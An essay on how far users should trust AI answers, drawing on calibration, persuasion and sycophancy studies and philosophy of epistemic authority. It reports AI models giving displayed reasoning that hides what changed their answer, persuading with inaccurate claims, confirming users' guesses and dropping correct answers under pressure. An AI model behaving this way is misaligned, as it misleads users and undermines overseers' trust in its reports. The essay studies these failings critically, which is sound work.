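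### What an explanation is worth

The indirect route works only if convincing explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and gives a convincing explanation with 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 760 of the 800 right ones and 180 of the 200 wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. An answer with a convincing explanation therefore has a 760 in 940 chance of being right, or 81%, which is only about one percentage point higher than the system's overall rate.

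If only 30% of the wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, the same explanation would raise the probability to 93%. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the rates at which right and wrong answers come with convincing explanations, which is 95 to 90 in the first case and 95 to 30 in the second. Better explanations don't help if the explanations of wrong answers improve just as much. In the first case, the lack of a convincing explanation is more informative than its presence. Only 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones lack one, so the probability falls to 67%.

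These figures are invented, but they show why a person's explanation has often been better evidence than a model's. A mechanic who doesn't understand carburetors will usually struggle to explain convincingly why the carburetor is at fault, and that struggle reveals his ignorance. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a right answer or a wrong one. In one experiment on how people judge such explanations, researchers had a model pick its most probable answer to a multiple-choice question and then explain it, whether or not it was right. Since every answer came with an explanation, having one was no evidence that the answer was right.

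### Confidence and length

That experiment comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether people can tell from a model's wording how likely it is to be right. When a model chooses among four options, it assigns each a probability, which ordinary users don't see. Steyvers and colleagues treated this probability as the model's confidence and compared it with the confidence of people who had read only the answer and its explanation.

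Confidence can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. It discriminates if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Imagine two systems that each get 80 of 100 questions right. One attaches a confidence of 80% to every answer. The other attaches 96% to 50 answers, 48 of them right, and 64% to the other 50, 32 of them right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check.

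The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Some judged answers that GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 gave to exam questions, and others judged answers that a small version of GPT-4o gave to trivia questions. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer to each was right. The researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

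The models' own confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. For people reading the answers, the figure was about 59% or 60%, where guessing would give 50%. On the examination questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence scores therefore contained much information that readers did not get from the text.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who read only a statement of confidence.

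Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Expressed doubt can therefore be useful if it tracks the model's actual chance of being right. The models in this study are long outdated, and newer ones may word their doubts more accurately. A user can test this by counting how many of the answers a system gave at 90% confidence turn out to be right.

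In the examination part, however, people also had to answer each question themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make their answers more accurate. Across those experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They knew too little to improve on an answer they doubted, and a warning is much more useful to someone who can check another source.

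### A conversational manner

Chatbots use the word "I" and answer follow-up questions. Heersmink and colleagues add that ChatGPT's replies appear word by word, almost as if a person were writing them, and that the pause beforehand can feel like thinking. They suggest that these features lead some users to trust the output too much.

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested how conversational manner affected 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared selection and received false information in reply. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so, and it came with one of four verification arrangements: none, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button participants had to press before continuing, or an optional button.

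McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when it made blatantly false claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people ordinarily assume machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement, but a conversational manner keeps this assumption from coming to mind.

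The warning icon alone made little difference. Trust fell only among people who pressed a verification button. Nearly half pressed it when it was optional, but they may already have been more suspicious than the rest, which could make the optional button look more effective than it is. The compulsory button avoids this problem because people didn't choose whether to press it.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so the experiment cannot show whether a conversational manner makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just more trusting of both. Either way, the manner is not evidence of whether an answer is true, because developers choose it for the whole product and it accompanies right and wrong answers alike.

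### Displayed reasoning

Many recent models generate intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. This lets the model do more computation, and Lack and colleagues accept that it can make answers more accurate and easier to evaluate and moderate. Users may see the full text, a smaller model's summary of it, or only a label such as "planning".

Lack and colleagues object to offering this text to users as an explanation. It reads like deliberation, with assumptions that the writer appears to reconsider and revise, and this encourages people to see the system as a thinker. That alone isn't enough to make them defer to it, since people don't let just anyone calculate a drug dose. But people also tend to regard machines as precise and objective, and many already believe that AI is better than human experts. To a user who thinks this way, the displayed steps look like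 an expert's reasons, and she may let them replace her own weighing of the evidence. In a medical study that Lack and colleagues cite, some participants shown an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

This claim rests on argument rather than experiment, and Lack and colleagues acknowledge that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. The studies they cite on whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice mostly concern medicine and explanations other than displayed reasoning, and one found experienced physicians more resistant than laypeople.

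The displayed steps may also not be the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model then switches to C, and the displayed reasoning argues for C without mentioning the professor, it has left out what changed the answer. Lack and colleagues cite several studies, one of them by Anthropic, as evidence that displayed reasoning does not always reflect the actual process. They add that the reasoning may be mistaken even when it is displayed faithfully.

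How much this matters depends on how the user reads the reasoning. If she takes it as a sign that the system has considered the question carefully, which is Goldman's indirect route, it matters a great deal. But she can also use the steps directly. Suppose a tenant asks how much notice she must give, and the displayed steps include the assumption that her lease began in March. She knows it began in May, so she has reason to ask again, whatever role that assumption played in producing the answer. A mathematician can likewise check a proof without knowing how its author found it.

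This is a good reason to show the reasoning, and it makes Lack and colleagues' recommendation to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all seem too strong. The tenant would lose the chance to correct a mistake about her own lease, which she is better placed to notice than the system is. She can do this only for the exoteric steps, though. If another step is a claim about what the housing statute requires, she has to trust it or look it up, and finding no mistakes about her lease is weak evidence that the answer is right about the law.

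### Being convinced

Sometimes a user accepts an answer simply because it convinces her. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the human persuaders did.

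In the last experiment, participants could give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from quantity. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had since received about eight hours of coaching.

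The accuracy of the claims seems to have mattered little. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers assigned length and speed at random but not accuracy, so the evidence about false claims is only correlational.

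A chatbot answering a question about a lease hasn't been instructed to persuade anyone. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants surveyed again five to ten months later. But the tenant judges her answer with the same faculties as these participants. An earlier study of 19 models and 707 political issues gives her another reason for caution. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. If this holds outside politics, the more convincing of two versions of a model may be the less reliable one.

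In many debating competitions the organisers assign the sides, so a win is evidence that the winners argue well, not that their side is right. Similarly, if a source can argue equally persuasively for either side of any question, its persuasiveness is not evidence that its answer is right. Suppose the source is right 80% of the time, and a user finds 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones convincing. When an answer convinces the user, the probability that it is right is still 80%.

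### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue that it can mislead even a perfectly rational user, and they tested the idea with a version of a classic puzzle. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their current guess and received another example. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel confirmed, although the example fits both rules.

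The argument uses Bayes' rule. A user who has guessed the rule *h\** assumes that the next example, *d*, comes from the true rule. She therefore multiplies her belief in each possible rule *h* by *p*(*d* | *h*), the probability of seeing that example if *h* were true, and rescales. But she has told the chatbot her guess, and a sycophantic chatbot draws the example from *p*(*d* | *h\**). As the examples accumulate, she becomes more and more certain of *h\**, whatever the true rule is. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users' guesses are drawn from their initial beliefs, the average probability of each rule is the same after the exchange as before, so the users become more confident but, taken together, get no closer to the truth.

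In the experiment, 29.5% of participants found the rule when the chatbot showed them random even numbers. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, which nobody had instructed to flatter users, 5.9% did. That is close to the 8.4% who succeeded when the researchers told the chatbot to confirm each guess, and both versions raised people's confidence by a similar amount. Confirming examples are especially misleading in this puzzle, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary questions. The comparison with random numbers was also exploratory.

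Pressure from a user can also make a model change a correct answer. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and then repeatedly challenged its answers, pushing for alternatives that were often wrong. Under this pressure, the model was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% accurate with no special instructions, and 8.7% accurate when told to agree and validate.

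They also had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions, and another 198 use one for feedback on their emails. People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. The ratings suggest that people's trust depends partly on how agreeable a system is, so a feeling of trust is a poor guide to accuracy. They don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions were matters of opinion, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

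A user who challenges an answer and gets a different one can't easily tell whether she has corrected a mistake or caused one. She will learn more by asking again in a new conversation without revealing which answer she favours, because then the reply can't simply follow her opinion.

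## Deciding how much weight to give the answer

Suppose a woman believes her late father's will is valid, although only one person witnessed it. A chatbot tells her it is invalid because the law requires two witnesses. She knows the system is usually right about wills, and the wording of its answer gives her no further help in judging whether it is right this time. She has to decide whether to set aside her own reasons for thinking the will valid and believe the system, or to treat its answer as one more piece of evidence, probably the strongest, and weigh it together with the rest.

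Philosophers call setting one's own reasons aside "preemption" and weighing everything together the "total evidence view." Both are views about how to respond to an epistemic authority, someone substantially better placed than oneself to find the truth in some domain. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, explains that the gap must be substantial. A person who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority also depends on who is asking. A grandmother who explains to a child how fish breathe is an authority for the child but not for an ichthyologist.

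### The case for setting one's own reasons aside

Joseph Raz developed the idea of preemption for political and legal authority, and Linda Zagzebski adapted it to belief in a 2012 book. As Zagzebski (2014) restates it in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, learning that an authority believes some proposition *p* gives me a reason that replaces my own reasons about *p* rather than adding to them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver is in a hurry and would hate to pay a fine, but if he accepts the authority of the law, he stops without weighing these things against each other. He still knows he is in a hurry, but this no longer affects his decision. Some critics doubt that anyone can treat their own reasons this way, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology deserves a closer look.

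Zagzebski thinks I should treat someone as an authority when I judge, as conscientiously as I can, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working the question out myself. She says even a GPS device can be authoritative for her, although authority between people also involves a kind of trust that nobody has in a navigation system.

Her main argument comes from Raz and concerns track records. Suppose I know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do on some range of questions. I form my own opinion each time, then give the authority's verdict extra weight whenever we differ. When the extra weight brings me over to the authority's side, I make mistakes only as often as the authority does. When I still go against it, Raz says, I make mistakes as often as I always did. So I would do better to follow the authority every time.

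Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People try to predict the red flashes too, though they have no means of doing so. They tend to choose green on about three-quarters of the trials, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

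Lackey rejects preemption, but one of her examples is a good argument for it. In the example, someone knows that she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and that a colleague is excellent at it. If she weighs her colleague's verdict against her own impressions, she is using impressions she has reason to distrust and weighing them with the same faulty judgement. A man who badly wants his mole to be harmless is in a similar position when he weighs a dermatologist's opinion against his own.

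The philosopher Arnon Keren points out a third option, which is to suspend judgement when the expert and I disagree. I may miss a truth that way, but I avoid believing a falsehood. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgement too, and that I should follow the expert in this as in everything else. That is a good reply if the expert admits when the evidence is inconclusive, but it works less well for chatbots that hardly ever decline to answer, like those in the European Broadcasting Union's study.

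### The case for weighing everything

Lackey argues that we should treat experts as advisors rather than authorities. She imagines that she has conscientiously judged her pastor to be an authority on moral matters, and that he tells her women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her evidence about men and women, she has no evidence left on which to reject it. The same problem can affect a whole community. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may honestly judge that the group is more likely to be right than she is, because the group taught her how to judge.

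Jäger thinks this objection works only if believing that someone is an authority is enough to make him one. If an authority must actually be in a better position to know, racist leaders don't qualify. That seems correct, but it doesn't help the woman who grew up in the group much, because she can't tell that her leaders fail the test. Lackey's later *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* adds the case of experts who prey on the people who defer to them. Their victims would also need to use their own evidence to find out what was happening.

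Jäger's own first objection is that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot planned a long flight that passed point A at 9,500 feet and went on to point B. His instructor called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet through C and D instead, without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed, but he couldn't know whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind the original plan, which may have been good.

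A different difficulty arises when the authority agrees with me, a case Jäger had already raised in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Katherine Dormandy made the point with probabilities. Let *a* be the fact that the authority believes *p*, and let *r* be another good reason I have for believing *p*. If the two are independent and neither makes the other less likely, then

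P(*p* | *a* and *r*) > P(*p* | *a*)

A person who discards *r* because the authority agrees with her therefore gives up some of her support for *p*.

Defenders of preemption answer that this often counts the same evidence twice. If my doctor has already considered my fever in diagnosing flu, I shouldn't add the fever to her diagnosis as a further reason. Jäger doubts that anyone has spelled this answer out properly. But Goldman's test for a second expert's opinion can also be applied to reasons, which gives the answer a fairly clear meaning. My reason adds nothing if, given the authority's verdict, I would be as likely to have it whether *p* was true or false.

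Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* seems to offer the best argument of this kind. He compares learning an expert's verdict to learning that a red lamp is shining on objects that look red. Their looking red is then no longer evidence that they are red, though they still might be. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater, as opposed to a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false.

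Grundmann then imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein denied that there is always a fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests that there is, but Einstein had that experience too and was much better at judging what it showed. If Sara weighs her experience alongside his verdict, her view will differ at least slightly from his, and she has good reason to think any such difference is a mistake. So she should stop using her experience as evidence on this question.

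Grundmann says the argument applies only if Sara has no reason to think that she has evidence Einstein lacks, that he relied on considerations from outside physics, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. She should still give the same weight as before to anything she has reason to think he didn't consider.

Grundmann also denies that sounding absurd is a reason to reject an answer. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator, the rope will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round. Most people expect almost no gap, so a person who rejected every answer that struck her as crazy would reject this correct one. On his view, a patient whose doctor prescribes 40,000 pills can refuse because nobody could physically swallow them, which she can know without medical training, and not because the advice sounds mad.

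### A disagreement in numbers

An example shows how much the two views differ in practice. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 95% of the time, while a user is right 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that she is just as likely to be wrong when the system is right as when it is wrong. They are then both right on 66.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.70) and both wrong on 1.5% (0.05 × 0.30). Out of 1,000 questions:

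| | Questions | System right | User right | Chance the system is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 680 | 665 | 665 | 98% |
| They disagree | 320 | 285 | 35 | 89% |

On these numbers, a user who practises preemption believes the system every time, with 95% confidence. A user who weighs all her evidence also believes it every time, because even when they disagree, the system is much more likely to be right than she is. But she is 98% confident when they agree and 89% confident when they don't.

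That difference can still be useful. The system makes 50 mistakes, and 35 of them are among the 320 disagreements. If the user has time to check about a third of the answers, she should check the ones she disagrees with, which would find 70% of the mistakes. A user who has set her own opinion aside doesn't know which answers she disagrees with.

All of this depends on the user's errors being independent of the system's. If the user's opinions rest entirely on things the system has already taken into account, as Sara's do with Einstein, she would disagree with the system just as often when it was right as when it was wrong. She could still be right 70% of the time, if she agreed with about 72% of the system's right answers and 72% of its wrong ones. But the system would be right 95% of the time whether she agreed or not, so in this case Grundmann is correct that her opinion deserves no weight.

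A user can tell which situation is closer to hers by reviewing questions whose answers she has since learned. If she disagreed with the system on 30% of the questions it got right and 70% of those it got wrong, her disagreement helps identify its errors, which it wouldn't if the two percentages were about the same. Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medical AI uses a different scientific method from the one behind medical practice. If so, doctors and AI systems may well make mistakes on different patients, which would be a reason to keep both opinions.

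To do better than 95%, the user has to override the system sometimes, and her accuracy depends heavily on when she does. If she overrode it in a randomly chosen tenth of their disagreements, or 32 questions, she would be right on three or four of them, and her accuracy would fall to 92.5%. If she instead overrode it only in the tenth of disagreements where she had evidence it lacked, she might be right in 80% of them. She would then correct about 26 of its mistakes and replace about six of its right answers with wrong ones, so her accuracy would rise to 96.9%.

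She gains as long as she is right in more than half of the cases in which she overrides the system. But an 80% success rate is demanding, because she has to use her extra evidence to identify about 26 of the 35 disagreements in which she was right. With a 60% success rate in the same 32 cases, she would reach only 95.6% accuracy.

The example also shows a limit of Raz's argument. He assumed that I make mistakes at my usual rate whenever I go against the authority. But if I weigh the evidence well, I go against the authority only when my own evidence is unusually strong, and in those cases I may be right more often than the authority is. Raz did state his assumption that "no other relevant information" was available. The people predicting the flashing light had no such information, which is why they did worse than the rats.

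### Can a machine be an authority?

Raz and Zagzebski mostly had people and institutions in mind, but Rico Hauswald argued in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that some AI systems can be epistemic authorities too. These systems would probably not qualify if an authority had to hold beliefs and be able to explain its reasons. Hauswald favours a functional view, on which an authority only needs to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge.

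Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, builds on this by pointing out that some systems already do work that people used to bring to experts, such as diagnosing disease and assessing financial risk, and that in some narrow fields they make fewer errors than the experts. Their users can't follow how they reach their results, but patients usually can't follow a specialist's reasoning either. Lange also argues that we should reject theories on which authorities must have beliefs, because it is so natural to regard these systems as authorities. But finding it natural to regard something as an authority doesn't show that it is one, since plenty of people have regarded horoscopes that way.

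Others disagree. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems can't have genuine expertise, and they reject the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on a system. They allow AI a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. That may be a good reason not to call them authorities, but the woman with the will can't use it to judge how likely the answer is to be true, which she needs to know to decide how much weight to give it.

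Nick Bostrom made the most far-reaching case for deferring to a machine in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about systems that would greatly outperform people in virtually every field. According to his principle of epistemic deference, such a system's beliefs would be more likely to be true than ours on most topics, so we should defer to its opinion whenever feasible. He proposed this while discussing which values to give a superintelligence. He thought that since we may be badly wrong about ethics, we should leave some of the work of choosing those values to a mind that would do it better.

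This is the track-record argument with the largest possible gap between authority and user, which makes it hard to reject. But the principle is difficult to apply because it concerns what the system believes, while people see only what it writes, and training or a developer's instructions could make the two differ. Even a vastly superior intellect might also be worse placed than we are to answer some questions. Grundmann gives the example of a physician who scans and tests a patient and then tells him that he isn't in pain. The patient can reject this, because feeling pain is a better way to find out about it than any scan.

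### Lange's four conditions

Lange uses the term "AI preemptionism" for the view that an authoritative AI's answer should replace the user's own reasons. He rejects this view because he thinks three standard objections to preemption apply more strongly to machines than to people.

Authorities can overlook things. Lange fears that when an opaque system has an impressive record, users will assume it has already considered whatever they know, and will defer to it even more completely than to a human expert, whose limits are easier to see.

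Lange also thinks that machines can trap people in a corrupt community of belief more firmly than human leaders can. Algorithms influence what people see and believe, often without their noticing. People sometimes recognize a bad human authority because he hesitates, contradicts himself or ignores the standards of his field, but Lange thinks AI systems give few such signs.

His remaining worry is that preemption can make people give up good reasons. A doctor who defers to a colleague can usually reconstruct much of the colleague's reasoning, because they had similar training. If she defers to a system that displays only a diagnosis, she gives up her own medical reasons without getting any from the system.

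These objections are not equally strong. The first is mainly about how people are likely to behave, so a defender of preemption could accept it and reply that such users are wrong to assume that the system has their evidence. The claim about missing signs of failure applies better to a program that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, whose answers may contain visible doubts and contradictions, though readers often judge such signs badly. The loss of good reasons matters most for professionals, since a layperson may have few to lose.

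Lange proposes that a user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, under any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the domain for which the system has been validated.
- **Undermined reliability.** There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
- **Conflicting authority.** A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
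- **Novel evidence.** The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, she defers.

Any of these conditions could apply to the woman with the will. Perhaps people have tested the system only on English law, and her father lived in Scotland, where a will with one witness can be valid. The system might tend to cite repealed statutes. Her solicitor might disagree with it. Or she might not have told the system where her father lived, because it didn't occur to her that it mattered.

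In that last case she can tell the system and ask again, as Lange also suggests. She should mention Edinburgh without saying which answer she hopes for. If the new answer takes account of Scots law, she no longer has evidence the system lacks, and the ordinary reasons for deferring apply again.

Lange adds that people who have to watch for these conditions stay involved, which he hopes will protect their expertise. His account also gives human oversight a purpose apart from ethics or politics, because somebody has to notice when a condition holds. And it explains why distrust of an untested system can be rational. He thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. Medical imaging programs come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical trials, stick to a narrow task and let doctors question odd results.

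#### Is this still preemption?

Lange presents his account as a total evidence view, but he concludes that the user should defer, and it is hard to find a case where his account differs from a careful version of preemption. Grundmann's version of preemption applies only within the expert's domain. A user can stop regarding a source as an authority if she has independent evidence that it is unreliable. According to Jäger, Grundmann also counts disagreement among authorities as a reason laypeople can use against one of them. Evidence the expert hasn't considered keeps its weight. These exceptions cover all four of Lange's conditions.

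An example from Grundmann and Jan Constantin shows the similarity. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann say that the layperson may trust her eyes, because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's, so the question no longer falls within the astronomer's authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose her authority when the layperson does see the comet, which is odd. The oddness is mostly in the wording, since someone who can see the comet no longer needs the prediction. Lange would say that the layperson has novel evidence, and he too would let her trust her eyes.

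Lange says in a footnote that his defeaters either contradict the answer or call the evidence into question, whereas Constantin and Grundmann's concern the credibility of its source. This difference affects the explanation of why someone should stop deferring, but it doesn't obviously affect when she should stop.

Lange's rule differs from a full total evidence view when the user has a different opinion but no new evidence. On the total evidence view, her disagreement should lower her confidence from 95% to 89% in the example above. Under Lange's rule, she should defer, just as under preemption, so on this point his account is closer to Grundmann's than to Dormandy's. She should also defer when an answer merely sounds absurd, which Lackey would let her weigh against the expert, because absurdity isn't one of Lange's conditions unless it counts as evidence of unreliability.

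Philosophers who started on opposite sides have also moved closer together in other ways. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a restricted form of preemption that allows laypeople to disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) concludes that we should treat experts as authorities in some circumstances and as advisors in others.

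With AI, the more important question is how often the exceptions apply. Grundmann assumes that an expert will typically have considered all the relevant evidence a layperson has. That is plausible for Einstein and Sara, and fairly plausible for a doctor who has questioned and examined her patient, but a chatbot often has only what the user typed. The user should rarely have evidence the chatbot hasn't considered when she asks how many witnesses English law requires for a will, but she should often have some when she asks whether a particular will is valid. So she has good reason to defer on the general question and to keep weighing her own evidence on the particular one.

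### Trials of people and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. If people overrode AI systems only when they had good reason to, the two together should do better than either alone.

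People and AI together tended to do better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. In one of their examples, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The arithmetic above suggests why. When the system is much more accurate, most of a person's disagreements with it are her own mistakes, so she has to be very selective in overriding it.

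Those experiments used systems that are now old, but early trials with language models gave similar results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

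Later trials found larger benefits. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases on managing patients' care. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by about 6.5 percentage points, to roughly the level GPT-4 reached alone. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI diagnose cases separately. The AI then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over clinicians who used it was not statistically significant.

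Physicians in these trials did better with the AI's help, but there is no clear sign that they did better than the AI alone. This may be partly because the physicians and the AI worked from the same written cases. In a clinic, a physician can notice that a patient is short of breath on the stairs or hesitates when asked about alcohol. The trials left out such observations, which would have given physicians a good reason to override the AI. They are therefore good evidence about how well physicians improve on an AI's reading of a file, but weak evidence about what physicians add when they can see the patient.

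Extra information helps only if it reaches the system. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in only about a third of cases, and did no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Some left out important details, and some failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model made it. The opposite failing is to adopt an answer with hardly any scrutiny, which Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. The models in the study were well behind current ones. A newer model might ask better questions, but it would still depend on the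 user to answer them.

### Moral and practical questions

The example with 95% and 70% assumed that somebody could count the right answers, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for moral questions. Lackey quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that we identify experts most easily when we have an independent and uncontroversial check on who gets things right, and that we have no such check for morality. A user can't establish that a system is right about abortion 95% of the time without first deciding who is right about abortion. Bostrom's principle has the same difficulty. A superintelligence might understand ethics better than we do, but we couldn't confirm this from its record the way we can for predictions about proteins.

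Zagzebski nevertheless thinks that people can be justified in taking moral beliefs on authority, in the same way as other beliefs. Her view has some merit, particularly when a person's own interests are involved. Someone who wonders whether she owes her brother a share of an inheritance may reason her way to whatever answer suits her. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whom Lackey also quotes, argues that moral advice is useful because it can stop this sort of reasoning.

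But Zagzebski distinguishes moral belief from moral understanding, which she thinks nobody can get from testimony alone. If a chatbot tells a man that he was unkind to a colleague, he may be right to believe it and apologise. If he doesn't see why it was unkind, though, he may well do it again. Jäger describes what he calls a Socratic authority, which suits this need better. It helps people understand a question by giving them new reasons and showing them how their old ones fit together, and it may not know the answer itself. Preemption would defeat the purpose here, because people have to work with their own reasons to understand anything.

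Goldman distinguishes primary questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, from secondary questions, such as which arguments people have given and how other thinkers have answered them. People who disagree completely about a primary question can agree about many of the secondary ones, so a user can check a system's reliability on those. She may have good reason to defer to it on what the arguments are while giving no special weight to its verdict on the primary question.

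Practical questions mix facts with what the user wants. Whether the woman should take the dispute over the will to court depends partly on her chances of winning, and the system may well estimate those better than she can. It also depends on how much she would mind a lasting quarrel with her brother. She knows more about that than the system does, and it is partly up to her.

Even when only the facts are in doubt, believing an answer is different from acting on it. Suppose a system identifies a wild mushroom as edible and the user thinks it is poisonous. If their answers are as reliable as in the example above, there is an 89% chance that the system is right, and she can reasonably believe that the mushroom is probably edible. But if being poisoned would be a hundred times as bad as missing the meal, she should eat it only if she is more than 99% sure it is edible, so she shouldn't eat it.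 Even if she had agreed with the system, the chance that the mushroom was edible would have been 98%, which is still too low.

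## Checking an answer you could not have produced

The user with the wild mushroom needs to be more than 99% sure before she eats it. She needs new evidence about this mushroom, because thinking harder about how much to trust the system won't make her that sure. Even if she couldn't have identified the mushroom herself, she can, for example, leave its cap on a sheet of paper overnight and check the colour of the spores that fall from it. The colour rules out some poisonous species.

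### When checking is easier than finding

Most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051, but they can check that 83 and 97 work with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the number. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, which took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on a single processor core, but a laptop can multiply the factors in well under a second. Someone who checks the result this way doesn't need to know how the team found the factors or whether the team is usually right.

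Checking loses this advantage when the answer is that something doesn't exist. If a system proposes a delivery route of under 400 kilometres, the driver can add up the distances to check its length, but that won't confirm a claim that no shorter route exists. The scientist who had Gemini summarise the literature can check a claim that somebody has already done his experiment by opening that one paper, but to check a claim that nobody has, he must search the literature himself, which is the work he wanted to avoid.

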